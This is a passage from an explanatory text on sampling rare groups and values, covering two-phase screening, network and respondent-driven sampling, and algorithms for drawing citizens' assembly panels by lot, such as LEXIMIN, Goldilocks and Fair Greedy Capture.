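This is two-phase screening, which uses a cheap, rough test to select people for an expensive, accurate one. Kalton and Anderson report two rules from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. The second test should cost at least six times as much as the first, and preferably 40 times or more. The first test must miss very few people. If 1% of the population has the trait, fewer than one in 400 of the people the first test rules out should have it.

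Even a test that passes Deming's second rule can lose a large part of the group. Suppose the first question rules out 95% of people, and 0.2% of the people it rules out have the trait. The people wrongly ruled out are then 0.19% of the population, or nearly a fifth of a group that makes up 1%. Wrongly keeping somebody is a much smaller problem, because the second test will rule them out, so the first question should err toward keeping people. Researchers studying deafness in children used a lower threshold for hearing loss when testing at home than they did later in the laboratory. A health service could first ask "Do you ever find it hard to talk on the phone?" and ask about the details later.

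Researchers often don't know how common a trait is, so they don't know how many people to screen. Kalton and Anderson suggest starting with a sample that would be large enough if the trait were as common as it could plausibly be, then using the result to calculate how many more people to contact.

Researchers can sometimes sort people by easily observed signs before asking them anything. Elliott describes a mental health study of Cambodian refugees in Long Beach, California, who had lived through the Pol Pot regime. A local expert walked past 5,555 homes and judged from the street which ones probably housed an eligible person, based on signs such as shoes outside the door, a Buddhist altar on the porch or lemongrass in the yard. The expert marked 18% of the homes as likely. Of these, 58% housed an eligible person, compared with 2% of the others. The researchers screened all of the likely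 homes and a quarter of the rest, and gave eligible people from the second group a weight of four.

The weights reduced the effective sample size by about a fifth. Even after allowing for that, screening cost 46% less than it would have without the expert. Both of the main conditions held, since the likely homes had a far higher rate of eligible households and contained 86% of them. The method worked because the refugees shared a culture as well as a history, but few experiences can be identified from outside a home.

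### Asking people about people they know

In network sampling, researchers draw an ordinary random sample and also ask each participant about a defined set of people, such as siblings. Someone with several siblings in different households has more chances of being included, so researchers count these links and give that person a smaller weight. A network sample can also include people in hospitals or prisons, whom household surveys leave out.

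The method works only if participants know who has the trait. A brother will know that his sister stutters but may not know that she wants time to finish her sentences, so organisers should find her through him and then ask her what she wants. Even then, they may not be able to reach her. In a survey of gardeners that Kalton and Anderson cite, participants gave enough information to contact only 70% of the neighbours they reported on. Kalton and Anderson also raise an ethical worry about approaching someone because a relative has disclosed that person's illness.

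Partial lists are another source. For a study of deaf people in Washington in the 1960s, researchers merged the lists of deaf organisations, schools and social agencies and included everyone eligible. They also sampled one in 120 of the area's population, to check the lists and give people who weren't on them some chance of selection. Anyone on two lists has two chances of selection, so researchers again need to give them a smaller weight or match the lists. Misspelt names make matching error-prone.

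Elliott sets stricter limits on using lists to supplement a survey's main sample. Lists of likely surnames identify roughly 70% of Chinese Americans, who make up about 1% of the US population, and about three-quarters of the people these lists pick out are Chinese American. Elliott advises that a supplement drawn this way should contain no more members of the group than the main sample does, and should cost at least 30% to 40% less per completed interview. A charity's membership list has the further weakness that its members may have come to want the same things.

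Snowball sampling, where participants suggest others, can find members of groups that are too rare to screen for affordably, provided the members know each other. People with more contacts are more likely to be included, so Kalton and Anderson consider snowballing better suited to exploration than to statistics. Detecting a value is a form of exploration, so snowballing can be used for it, but it will tend to miss people for whom isolation is part of the experience that organisers want to hear about.

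Respondent-driven sampling tries to make snowball samples usable for estimation. *A multicentre sero-behavioural survey for hepatitis B and C, HIV and HTLV*, a German study of people who inject drugs, explains the procedure. Researchers choose a few varied starters, called seeds, and give them coupons for up to three acquaintances each. Those who come get coupons too, and the researchers pay people both for taking part and for recruiting. If five seeds each bring three people, and each of those brings three more, the sample reaches 200 after three rounds. Because well-connected people are easier to reach, researchers ask participants how many members of the group they know, and count someone who knows 20 about half as much as someone who knows 10.

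*HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* counts more than 120 studies in over 20 countries that have used the method. In a review of 123 studies summarised in *Reaching the hard-to-reach*, all but 13 recruited more than 90% of the people they aimed for. But even when a study reaches its target, the accuracy of its weights depends on assumptions, for instance that people recruit at random from among their acquaintances and that the networks connect. According to *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling*, many studies don't report what a reader would need to check these assumptions. Moving recruitment online makes it cheaper and faster. But participants earn money for each new recruit, and Sosenko and Bramley (2022), in *Smartphone-based Respondent Driven Sampling (RDS)*, warn that online recruitment also exposes a study to serious fraud.

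Direct comparisons of these methods are scarce. Smith found two, both from South America. In one, snowballing and sampling at meeting places both over-represented people with close ties to the group. In the other, respondent-driven sampling covered a group better and faster than either of those methods. In practice researchers combine methods, as the introduction to Kalton's review in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2009) notes. The introduction also lists accumulating members of the group over several survey rounds, which suits organisations with regular surveys. A service that hears from 500 patients a year will have heard from about 25 members of a 1% group after five years.

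### A boost or a separate group

Understanding Society, a British survey that follows the same households over time, began with about 30,000 households, partly so that researchers could analyse small groups. Some groups still had too few people, and the survey later added an extra sample, known as a boost, of immigrants and ethnic minorities. Designers of such surveys can use census figures for small areas to decide where to look for members of these groups.

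Smith compares boosts with separate studies. In a boost, everyone answers the same questions, which makes comparisons easy but leaves little room for questions that matter only to the small group. A separate study can use whatever questions and recruitment methods best suit its participants, but funders find small studies easy to cut. Smith concludes that separate studies are usually better for very specialised groups, although ethnic minorities are large and well defined enough for a boost.

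The argument for a separate group is even stronger when the aim is to hear rare values. Suppose the health service keeps its proportional sample of 200 and adds 30 people from the stratum. The chance of missing the speech value falls from 13% to about 0.5%, while the chance of missing the night workers' value stays at 37% because nobody in the original sample loses a place. The service can base its estimates on the original 200, with equal weights, and hold longer conversations with the other 30. If it can run the separate group first, it can also ask the main sample about whatever it hears there. This requires 15% more participants. If the total can't grow, the next best choice is to double the stratum's places from 10 to 20.

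### How well demographics predict what people value

All these methods require organisers to choose a trait to look for. They usually choose age, sex, ethnicity or education, because censuses record these traits and most people will answer questions about them. It is less clear whether these traits predict what people value. Much of the recent evidence comes from people judging texts or AI responses, and judging a comment offensive is at best indirect evidence of what someone values.

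Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 550 people about some 2,300 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a colleague who is spreading lies. Ten people judged each dilemma, for a total of about 23,000 choices. Men and women both chose the more assertive course 49% of the time, and raters from the United States and England both chose the more empathetic course 42% of the time. The widest gap between sizeable groups was on empathy, where people aged 18 to 34 and those aged 45 to 54 differed by six percentage points.

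Nearly all the raters were American or British, so the result is weak evidence about wider cultural differences. The comparison also averages over hundreds of dilemmas. If younger people were more empathetic than older people about money and less so about family, the averages could still match. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) illustrates this problem using invented ratings of two comments. Men and women disagree sharply about both comments, but in opposite directions, so the difference between the sexes disappears when the ratings are pooled.

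Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, avoid this by comparing ratings of the same item. In three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated an item. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, when overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. But the differences were systematic. Wang and colleagues treat each rating as the sum of a general view of the item, a shift associated with the rater's group, and a remainder specific to the rater. Averaging over many raters in a group shrinks the remainder but not the group's shift, so a trait that barely helps predict one person's rating can still help predict a group's average.

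Demographic strata can be useful despite the 6.2% figure. In the health service example, patients with a speech difficulty on file are 19 times as likely as others to hold the value, and oversampling them works very well. Yet that stratum explains only 4.3% of the variation in who holds the value, because nine-tenths of its members don't hold it and half the holders are outside it. For a rare value, the share of variation explained will nearly always be small. Organisers need to know how much more common the value is inside the stratum than outside it, and what share of the holders the stratum contains. Studies of raters seldom report either.

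Other studies do find group differences. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that the odds of a Black annotator labelling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a white annotator. If white annotators labelled a tweet sexist 20% of the time, Black annotators would do so 58% of the time. But the odds for annotators from Africa were 0.06 times those of the comparison group, so recruiting "Black annotators" without asking where they lived could produce either result. Men and women labelled similarly. The tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels.

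*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) grouped several thousand annotators by how they rated hateful or toxic text, and found that the groups partly separated by race, income, parenthood and the importance of religion. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes conflicting earlier findings. One team found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education, while an analysis of eight datasets found that such traits explained only a limited part of the disagreement among annotators.

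Some disagreement may not follow any grouping. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos call ratings polarised when they cluster at two or more separate points on the scale. For each comment, they looked for any group of at least three raters, regardless of what its members had in common, that was not polarised internally. In two datasets with about five raters per comment, some comments had no such group, so no label could have explained the split. In two others, with around 70 or more raters per comment, every comment had one. The most likely reason for the difference is that five raters are too few. If five ratings are scattered, almost any three of them will look divided. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also suggest that the relevant group may be missing from such a small set of raters. They recommend about 20 raters per item.

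They then tested which labels were associated with polarisation, and found that race and gender were in most of the datasets. In the largest one, the association was strongest for transgender raters, followed by people who said toxic comments were never a problem, and then by Black raters. The result for transgender raters rests on only 31 cases. The scores are also hard to interpret. They interpret a positive score as meaning that a group disagrees with everyone else, but by their formula the score is positive when the group is more divided internally than a random group of the same size. Either way, the label is related to how opinion splits, but organisers deciding how many members of a group to recruit would want to know whether the group disagrees with others or within itself.

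### Asking about experience instead

A question about experience should find people who hold a value that comes from experience better than a question about age. Suppose patients over 65 are a fifth of the population and 2% of them hold the speech value, twice the average. Suppose 2% of all patients have put off a call because they find talking on the phone hard, and 40% of these hold the value. If the health service gives half of its 200 places to patients over 65, it has a 6% chance of missing the value. If it instead gives ten places to people who have put off a call, leaving 190 for other patients, the chance falls to 0.4%. For estimating an average among holders, the best allocation by age reduces the variance of the estimate by only 5%, while the best allocation by experience reduces it by 68%.

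Those rates are invented, and there is little evidence on real ones. In the largest dataset of Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, having been a target of toxic comments was associated with polarisation, but much more weakly than being Black or thinking that toxic comments are never a problem. But being a target is a broad category, which covered about a third of the cases. It includes both people who once got a rude reply and people whom strangers threatened for months. A useful question has to be narrow enough that a good share of those who say yes hold the value. Organisers can check this in a pilot of a few dozen people before they commit places.

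Experience is harder to use than age in other ways. No census counts the people who have put off a phone call, so organisers have to estimate the size of the stratum from their own screening before they can calculate weights. Membership can also change quickly. *Can respondent driven sampling be used to recruit new mothers?* defines new mothers as those with a baby under six months old. Many countries have no list of these women, and each woman soon leaves the group. People may also not admit to an embarrassing experience, which is another reason to word the first question generously.

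Organisers could also screen on attitude, for example by inviting people who say that the current telephone service doesn't work for them. This can find people who hold the value but whom a question about experience would miss, such as the sister of a man who stutters. But it selects people for their conclusion rather than their reason for it, so the places may go to patients who are angry about waiting times. It also makes it easy for an organiser to recruit only one side of an argument. This imbalance matters less in a separate group that suggests considerations than in a panel that votes.

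Screening of either kind covers only what organisers think to ask about. The health service might set places aside for patients who find it hard to talk on the phone but not think of those who work nights. It would then hear from night workers only through the places it fills at random from everybody, and with 190 such places it would still miss their value more than a third of the time.

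## Drawing a panel by lot

Organisers of a citizens' assembly hold the lottery in two stages because most people chosen at random will decline to take part. First they write to thousands of randomly chosen residents, and those who volunteer form the pool. Then they draw the panel from the pool under quotas, which set the minimum and maximum number of members with a given trait. For example, a 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women.

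The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, counted 716 assemblies and similar processes held in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023.

### Who volunteers

Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, found a median acceptance rate of 4% among the 343 cases in the OECD's database with a usable figure, and 90% of those cases had a rate below 11%. About half the records have no figure, and organisers don't all count acceptances in the same way. For example, recruiters for the UK's 2017 Citizens' Assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to join the pool, so the acceptance rate is either 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted.

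A low acceptance rate does no harm if people refuse at random, but a rare group that is less willing than others to take part can be lost before selection begins. Suppose organisers write to 10,000 people and will seat 50 of the volunteers. If one person in a hundred holds a particular value, about 100 people who hold it will get a letter. If 4% of everyone else accepts, the pool will contain about 400 people, each with a one-in-eight chance of a seat in a simple random draw.

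| Invited holders who volunteer | Holders expected in the pool | Chance that the pool includes a holder | Chance that the panel does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 98% | 39% |
| 2% | 2 | 87% | 22% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 39% | 6% |

No method of selection can do better than the third column. If only 1% of holders volunteer, organisers who knew which volunteers were holders, and kept a seat for one, would still have nobody to fill it 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of getting at least one holder into the pool, they would have to send 30,000 letters to reach about 300 holders.

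Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly in 2020, sent that many letters and still got too few volunteers who were unconcerned about climate change. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the letters reached 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715 volunteered for 110 seats. Only four volunteers were "not at all concerned", although that group's proportional share was 6.5 seats. These figures imply that about one in 900 unconcerned people volunteered, compared with one in 35 overall.

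Spada and Peixoto cite a study by Jacquet that found six reasons people refuse, including scheduling conflicts, a dislike of public meetings and doubt that the assembly will change anything. Governments can partly address that doubt, and the OECD considers commitment from public decision-makers a key factor in high response rates. Spada and Peixoto are less hopeful that making assemblies permanent would help. In the OECD's data, Belgium's assembly had a 3% acceptance rate and Ireland's two had 10% and 7.5%, while Georgia, which had hardly any experience of assemblies, reached 44%. These are too few cases to settle much. Better pay or a more credible promise to act on the results would probably bring in more volunteers, but someone who stutters may still dread a weekend of public speaking.

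### Choosing among the volunteers

Suppose half of a city's adults are graduates, and graduates are four times as likely to volunteer as everyone else. A pool of 100 volunteers will contain about 80 graduates. If a panel of ten must have five graduates and five others, each graduate has a 5 in 80 chance of a seat, or 6.25%, and each of the others has a 5 in 20 chance, or 25%. No draw that meets this quota can give everyone an equal 10% chance. If the quota allows between four and six graduates, organisers can always seat six, which raises the graduates' chance to 7.5% and lowers everyone else's to 20%.

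Real assemblies have quotas on several traits at once, and organisers need software to find a panel that meets them all. Older programs filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to make a quota hard to meet later. They usually found a valid panel, but they didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, ran one such program 10,000 times on each of ten real pools of volunteers. In nine of the pools, some volunteers had almost no chance of a seat. They tended to be people with many traits overrepresented in the pool.

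Their replacement, called LEXIMIN, makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. The software starts with a few valid panels and works out the fairest probability of drawing each one. It then looks for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and recalculates, until no new panel helps. Finally, the organisers draw one panel from the list, which they can do in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers numbered 1,000 panels from 000 to 999 and drew the three digits with lottery machines.

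The largest of the ten pools had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so equal odds would have given each volunteer a 6.4% chance. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03% chance under the older program and a 2.6% chance under LEXIMIN. This matters for rare values because a person whose listed traits are common may have had a very uncommon experience. If the pool has many retired graduates, the older program might almost never seat the only one who stutters.

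### Correcting for reluctance

LEXIMIN evens out chances among people who have already volunteered, but a person's overall chance of reaching the panel also depends on how likely they are to volunteer. In their 2020 paper, Flanigan and colleagues try to equalise this overall chance by giving each volunteer a chance of selection inversely proportional to their estimated willingness to volunteer. In the example, graduates are four times as willing, so each of the other volunteers should have four times a graduate's chance of selection. That gives graduates a 6.25% chance and the others 25%, the same as under the five-and-five quota.

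The two methods differ when there are several traits. The 2020 method estimates a person's willingness by multiplying a baseline by a factor for each trait. If being under 30 halves a person's willingness and having no degree halves it again, a young volunteer without a degree is a quarter as willing as an older graduate and gets four times the chance of selection. Separate quotas on age and education don't guarantee that fourfold chance.

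Organisers know the traits of people who volunteered but not of those who ignored the invitation. So the researchers compared Climate Assembly UK's pool of volunteers with 1,915 people from a general social survey, and used the differences to estimate how willing different people were to take part. They then simulated many rounds of invitations and draws. Their method gave everyone nearly the same chance of reaching the panel. Under an older program, some people had less than half an equal chance and others had 1.3 times an equal chance. The simulation assumed the estimates of willingness were correct, so it tested only the selection method.

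The correction can only use traits that appear on both the registration form and the survey. If stuttering halves people's willingness to volunteer and neither includes it, the correction will treat volunteers who stutter like fluent volunteers of the same age and education. People who stutter will then have half the chance of reaching the panel that they should have.

### Combinations of traits

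A 40-person panel of 20 men under 45 and 20 women over 45 meets half-and-half quotas for sex and for age but includes no women under 45. The two quotas allow any number of women under 45 from 0 to 20.

Organisers could set quotas on combinations of traits, but they would soon run out of seats. Spada and Peixoto consider five equal groups each for age, income, education and region, plus two sexes. That makes 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a proportional panel with at least one person from each would need 1,250 members. If one of the four traits instead marks out a minority of 1%, the panel would need 5³ × 100 × 2 = 25,000 members. In practice, recruiters for small panels often strictly control combinations of two or three traits and treat the rest as looser targets.

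In practice, how often quotas leave out a combination of traits depends on how many traits it includes. In one large pool, the 2021 study by Flanigan and colleagues found that LEXIMIN and the older program were about equally accurate at representing groups defined by a few traits, such as young women. The people the older program almost never chose had many common traits.

LEXIMIN's short list of panels is a different weakness. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead gives every valid panel the same chance of being chosen. Organisers could do this by drawing random panels from the pool until one meets the quotas, but that would take far too long. The researchers wrote software that gets the same result faster, and it worked for 78 of 86 real pools.

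They also made a version that aims for the same individual chances as LEXIMIN but otherwise chooses as randomly as possible. On the 39 pools that every method could handle, its panels contained about 10% more distinct combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's. In another test, they removed the quotas on one trait at a time and checked how often the panel met them anyway. In many cases, no panel on LEXIMIN's list met the removed quotas. This test is the closest to the problem of rare values, because an experience that nobody thought of has no quota.

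Giving every panel the same chance makes volunteers' chances less equal. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4%, compared with 8% under LEXIMIN. The version designed to match LEXIMIN's chances should largely avoid this, but it ran successfully on only 48 of the 86 pools.

Equal individual chances also do little to determine which people sit together. Suppose two volunteers share a rare experience and each has a 10% chance of a seat. The chance that at least one of them gets a seat is 10% if they always appear on the same panels, and 19% if the draw selects them independently.

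The blog post *No Stratification Without Representation* (Gölz, 2019) summarises a proof that quotas for some groups needn't make representation much less reliable for others. If organisers fill seats from separate groups in proportion to each group's size, the number of seats that any other group gets will vary at most negligibly more than in a plain draw, and often less. But the proof assumes that everyone who is drawn takes part, and Gölz warns that self-selection invalidates the guarantee.

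### False answers

Volunteers report their own traits, and some traits greatly raise their chance of being selected. Suppose an assembly on climate change must seat at least four people who are not at all concerned about it, and only four such people volunteer. If one more volunteer falsely claims to be unconcerned, there are five candidates for at least four seats, so their average chance of selection is at least 80%, while the average for the whole pool may be about 6%. The false claimant may also take a seat from someone who really holds the view.

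LEXIMIN is especially easy to exploit because it raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a rule called Goldilocks that limits both. It minimises the sum of two ratios:

largest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ smallest chance

In the example with graduates, the strict quota gives 25/10 + 10/6.25 = 4.1. Always seating six graduates lowers this to 20/10 + 10/7.5 = 3.3, so it is the better choice under Goldilocks. In most of the real pools tested, the rule brought the smallest chance of selection close to the highest possible value and the largest chance close to the lowest possible value at the same time. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that giving every valid panel the same chance also resists false answers well, under certain assumptions about the pool.

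Neither method helps in the climate example, because any valid panel must seat at least four of the five candidates. More volunteers with the scarce trait would help, which is another reason to send more letters. Seats reserved for an experience that nobody can check have the same problem. Organisers could ask for evidence, but that may put off the people they want.

### Dropouts

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members never turn up. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, collected data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. Some of these groups were also hard to recruit, so they lose people during recruitment and again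 after selection.

Organisers often keep alternates ready, and some select an entire second panel in the same way as the first. Assos and colleagues estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate 300 sets of dropouts, and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. When the estimates were exactly right, a set of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as replacements chosen from the whole pool after the dropouts were known. The evidence from real dropouts is weaker, because the estimates fitted only one of three American assemblies. In the other two, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did best.

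*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) allows for bad estimates and for people dropping out together, as they might in a snowstorm. Its method picks a panel that should stay close to the quotas even then, and lets organisers set a minimum and maximum chance for each volunteer. Narrower limits make the chances more equal, but the remaining panel then tends to be further from its quotas. Too much caution about the estimates also tended to give worse results than too little.

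All these methods match replacements only on the listed traits. If the only member who stutters drops out, an alternate of the same age, sex and education probably won't stutter. Organisers who count on hearing about a particular experience should seat two people who have had it, or seat one and keep another as an alternate.

### Sampling by municipality

In Germany, each municipality keeps its own population register, and organisers have to ask each one for access. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) describes an assembly on nutrition whose organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident an equal chance of an invitation.

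Survey researchers would choose 80 places with probability proportional to size and sample the same number of people in each, here 250. But a village may have fewer than 250 residents, and many municipalities won't release more than about a tenth of their register. Survey researchers can make up for this by counting a villager's answers more than once, but the organizers of an assembly can't invite the same person twice. Gölz and colleagues therefore send fewer letters to small places and choose those places more often. A village that can take only 100 letters must be chosen two and a half times as often as it would be with 250. One of their methods goes through the municipalities from smallest to largest and divides among the larger ones the letters that small places can't take. It needs at most two more municipalities than the minimum possible.

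Residents then have equal chances, but the panel can still miss a value that is common in only a few places. In a country of 1,000 equally large towns, factory closures in five of them might have taught people there something that hardly anyone else knows. If organisers write to 80 towns at random, there is a 66% chance that none of the five gets a letter. If they could spread the same number of letters over all 1,000 towns, each town would get 20. When organisers know that an experience is local, they can draw from those places separately.

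### Extra seats and equal chances

Some organisers give small groups more seats than a proportional draw would. Organisers often over-recruit a minority that would otherwise have a single member, according to *3. Representative*, guidance from Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation. They may also recruit in person to top up groups that the lottery has left short. But the guidance rules out anyone in a group that campaigns for a particular position on the issue. That could exclude many of the people who have thought hardest about an experience, such as patients who campaign against automated phone lines.

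The organisers of British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform sent 23,034 invitations and got 1,715 volunteers. Of these, 964 came to selection meetings, and 158 were drawn by lot, according to a reader's comment under Gölz's post that cites the political theorist Robert Goodin. None of the 158 was Indigenous, and the organisers added two Indigenous members. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the absence, because a random draw of 158 would miss a group making up even 3% of the candidates less than 1% of the time. The assembly later recommended a new voting system by 146 votes to 7. Two votes made no difference to that result, but we can't tell from the vote whether the two members influenced the discussion.

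The main objection to extra seats is that they give people unequal chances, and many theorists regard equal chances as the best argument for choosing by lot. The objection is weak until a group's share of seats matches its share of the population. If its members are half as likely to volunteer, doubling their chance of selection gives them the same overall chance as everyone else.

Giving a group more than its share is more serious. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population but has three seats on a panel of 100. Its people are then three times as likely as others to get a seat. Organisers could defend this if the group has far more at stake, or because one person may not speak up. If each member independently has a 50% chance of getting the value into the record, three members together have an 88% chance.

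In a survey, design weights would shrink those three people's answers back to 1% of the total. A panel gives each member one vote, and Spada and Peixoto argue that weighting the votes would require a fundamental change in what people accept as legitimate. Some Brazilian cities favoured the preferences of excluded groups when residents helped set the budget, but such schemes are now being phased out.

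The effect on a vote is usually small. Giving this group two seats that would otherwise go to other people can turn a 52–48 majority into a tie, but can't overturn a wider one. The two seats matter more under the 80% threshold that several handbooks recommend, because 21 members can then block a proposal. Organisers could publish the result with and without the extra members, but with only three of them, doing so might reveal how they voted.

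Extra seats are easiest to defend when organisers say openly why they added them. Spada and Peixoto want assemblies to target groups that existing institutions leave out, and to stop claiming to represent the whole population. An assembly that says it is doing this can oversample those groups without misleading anyone. If organisers want the panel's vote to stand for the public's, they would do better to keep seats proportional and invite people with the rare experience to speak without voting.

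## Setting the size of the panel

Before organisers draw a panel, they must decide its size. Spada and Peixoto report that the median process in the OECD's database has 40 members and that three-quarters have fewer than 78. Only six have more than 800. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who first proposed bodies of this kind, had in mind about 1,000 members.

If one person in a hundred holds a value, a random panel of 40 has a 67% chance of including nobody who holds it (0.99⁴⁰), and a panel of 78 has a 46% chance. These figures assume that everyone drawn agrees to come.

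*Sample Size for Mini-Publics* (Carson, 2017) explains how the newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that runs citizens' juries, settled on about 40 members. The first American citizens' juries had 12 to 15 members, like a criminal jury, and decision-makers complained that this was too few to reflect the population. Australian organisers went up to 20 or 25 and then past 40, and found that larger juries worked just as well because members do much of the work in small groups. The foundation wants the public to see "people like me" on a jury, and Carson says that juries of 35 to 43 consistently achieve this. That may be true of age and sex, but about 1% of people stutter, and a random jury of 43 would include someone who stutters only about a third of the time.

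### When a group is entitled to a seat

A group that makes up 1% of the population would get 0.4 of a seat on a proportional panel of 40, which in practice means one seat or none. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) proposes a standard for such cases. If a panel has k seats and the population has n people, any group of n/k people is entitled to choose one member, a group twice as large two, and so on. A panel meets the standard, called the core, if no group could use its entitlement to choose people who would represent every one of its members better than the panel does.

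In the hypothetical city with 500,000 adults and 50 seats, a group needs 10,000 people to earn a seat, so the 5,000 who hold the value don't get one. They would if the assembly had 100 seats. If only one person in a thousand held the value, the assembly would need 1,000 seats for that group to get one.

| Seats | Smallest group entitled to a seat | Chance that a random panel has no holder of a 1% value | Margin of error on an evenly split question |
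|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.3% | 89% | 28 points |
| 40 | 2.5% | 67% | 15 points |
| 78 | 1.3% | 46% | 11 points |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 10 points |
| 370 | 0.27% | 2% | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 3 points |

Ebadian and Micha judge how well a panel represents someone by that person's distance from the closest panel member, or from the second or third closest if one isn't enough. They assume that there is a distance between any two people, based on traits such as age, education and ethnicity. Suppose a 40-year-old wants two members of about the same age. A panel aged 40, 40, 20 and 60 suits this person perfectly, while on a panel aged 30, 30, 50 and 50 the second-closest member is ten years away. Ebadian and Micha don't use averages because the average distance is ten years on both panels.

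A plain lottery often fails this standard. At 100 seats, a 1% group is entitled to a seat but gets none 37% of the time. In the hypothetical city, Ebadian and Micha's alternative, Fair Greedy Capture, draws a circle around every resident and widens all the circles at the same rate. As soon as a circle contains 10,000 people who aren't yet in a group, they become a group, and one of them, chosen at random, gets a seat. This continues until all 50 seats are filled. Each resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a seat, as in a plain lottery. If the residents don't divide evenly among the seats, the software splits some people's chances between groups, then finds a lottery over whole panels that keeps everyone's total chance equal.

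If the 5,000 holders were identical on the chosen traits and unlike everyone else, a 100-seat assembly selected this way would certainly include one. With 50 seats, the software would probably group them with the 5,000 people most like them, so the chance of selecting a holder would be about 50%, compared with 39% under a plain lottery. But the software needs data on the relevant traits for the whole population, and a population register shows age and address, not whether someone stutters. If the chosen traits are unrelated to the value, its holders will be scattered among the groups, and the chance of selecting one will be about the same as in a plain lottery.

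The choice of traits also determines who counts as a group. In American census data with five traits, including race, education and marital status, about 8.3% of the population gave the same answers on all five, which entitled them to three seats out of 40. A plain lottery gave them fewer than three in 36% of simulated draws, while Fair Greedy Capture gave them at least three. In British survey data with about 250 traits, no more than 0.2% of people shared the same answers on every trait, which was too few to earn a seat.

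Fair Greedy Capture guarantees only that no group could use the seats it is entitled to to bring every member more than six times closer to being represented. In the simulations, the factor stayed below 1.6. A panel that meets this standard can still consist entirely of men, so Ebadian and Micha suggest turning the groups into quotas and combining these with ordinary quotas. Organisers could then use the existing software for choosing among volunteers, if they know enough about the population to form the groups.

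The n/k rule also doesn't account for how much each group has at stake, so a group too small to qualify for a seat may still have a strong claim to be heard.

### Rotating panels

A group that is too small to get a seat on one panel can get one when several panels are held. The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* reports that the number of institutionalised deliberative processes, meaning those built into the ordinary work of government, rose from 22 to 41 between 2020 and 2023. One of the best known is in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, where a standing citizens' council has worked with rotating panels since 2019.

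Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, extend the entitlement by adding up the seats on successive panels. In their example, one group makes up half the population, another a quarter, and two more an eighth each. On a panel of four, the first group gets two seats, the second gets one, and the two small groups share the last. They can take turns, so each has had a seat after two panels.

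With panels of 40, a 1% group gets a seat by the third panel, when the total number of seats reaches 120. If organisers used plain lotteries, all three panels would have a 30% chance of missing the group. A group of one in a thousand doesn't get a seat until the 25th panel.

To plan five panels of 40, organisers could select all 200 people at once with Fair Greedy Capture, sort them into 40 sets of five similar people, and send one person from each set to each panel. Everyone in the population has the same chance of selection. Kalaycı and Micha prove that this gives every sufficiently large group its share of representatives, both on each panel and over all five, but the representatives may not be much like the group. On a single panel, the distance between a representative and the nearest member of the group may be up to 26 times the distance between the group's two least similar members.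 If those two members are a tenth as far apart as the two least similar people in the population, anyone would count as a representative.

Organisers might also want the running total to be proportional after every panel, in case the programme ends early. Kalaycı and Micha can guarantee this within a fixed factor if individual panels don't have to be proportional. If each panel must be proportional too, the guarantee becomes up to four times weaker with each extra panel in the plan. It remains an open question whether a fixed factor is possible when both are required.

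Rotation also helps only if later panels can still affect the decision. If this year's panel approves the automated phone line and next year's discusses housing, a caller who stutters gains little from a seat on the housing panel.

### How large a panel must be to resemble the population

The n/k rule doesn't help much in choosing a panel's size, because its standard changes with the number of seats. A panel of 100 has to include groups that a panel of 40 can leave out. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) instead compares panels of every size with the whole population.

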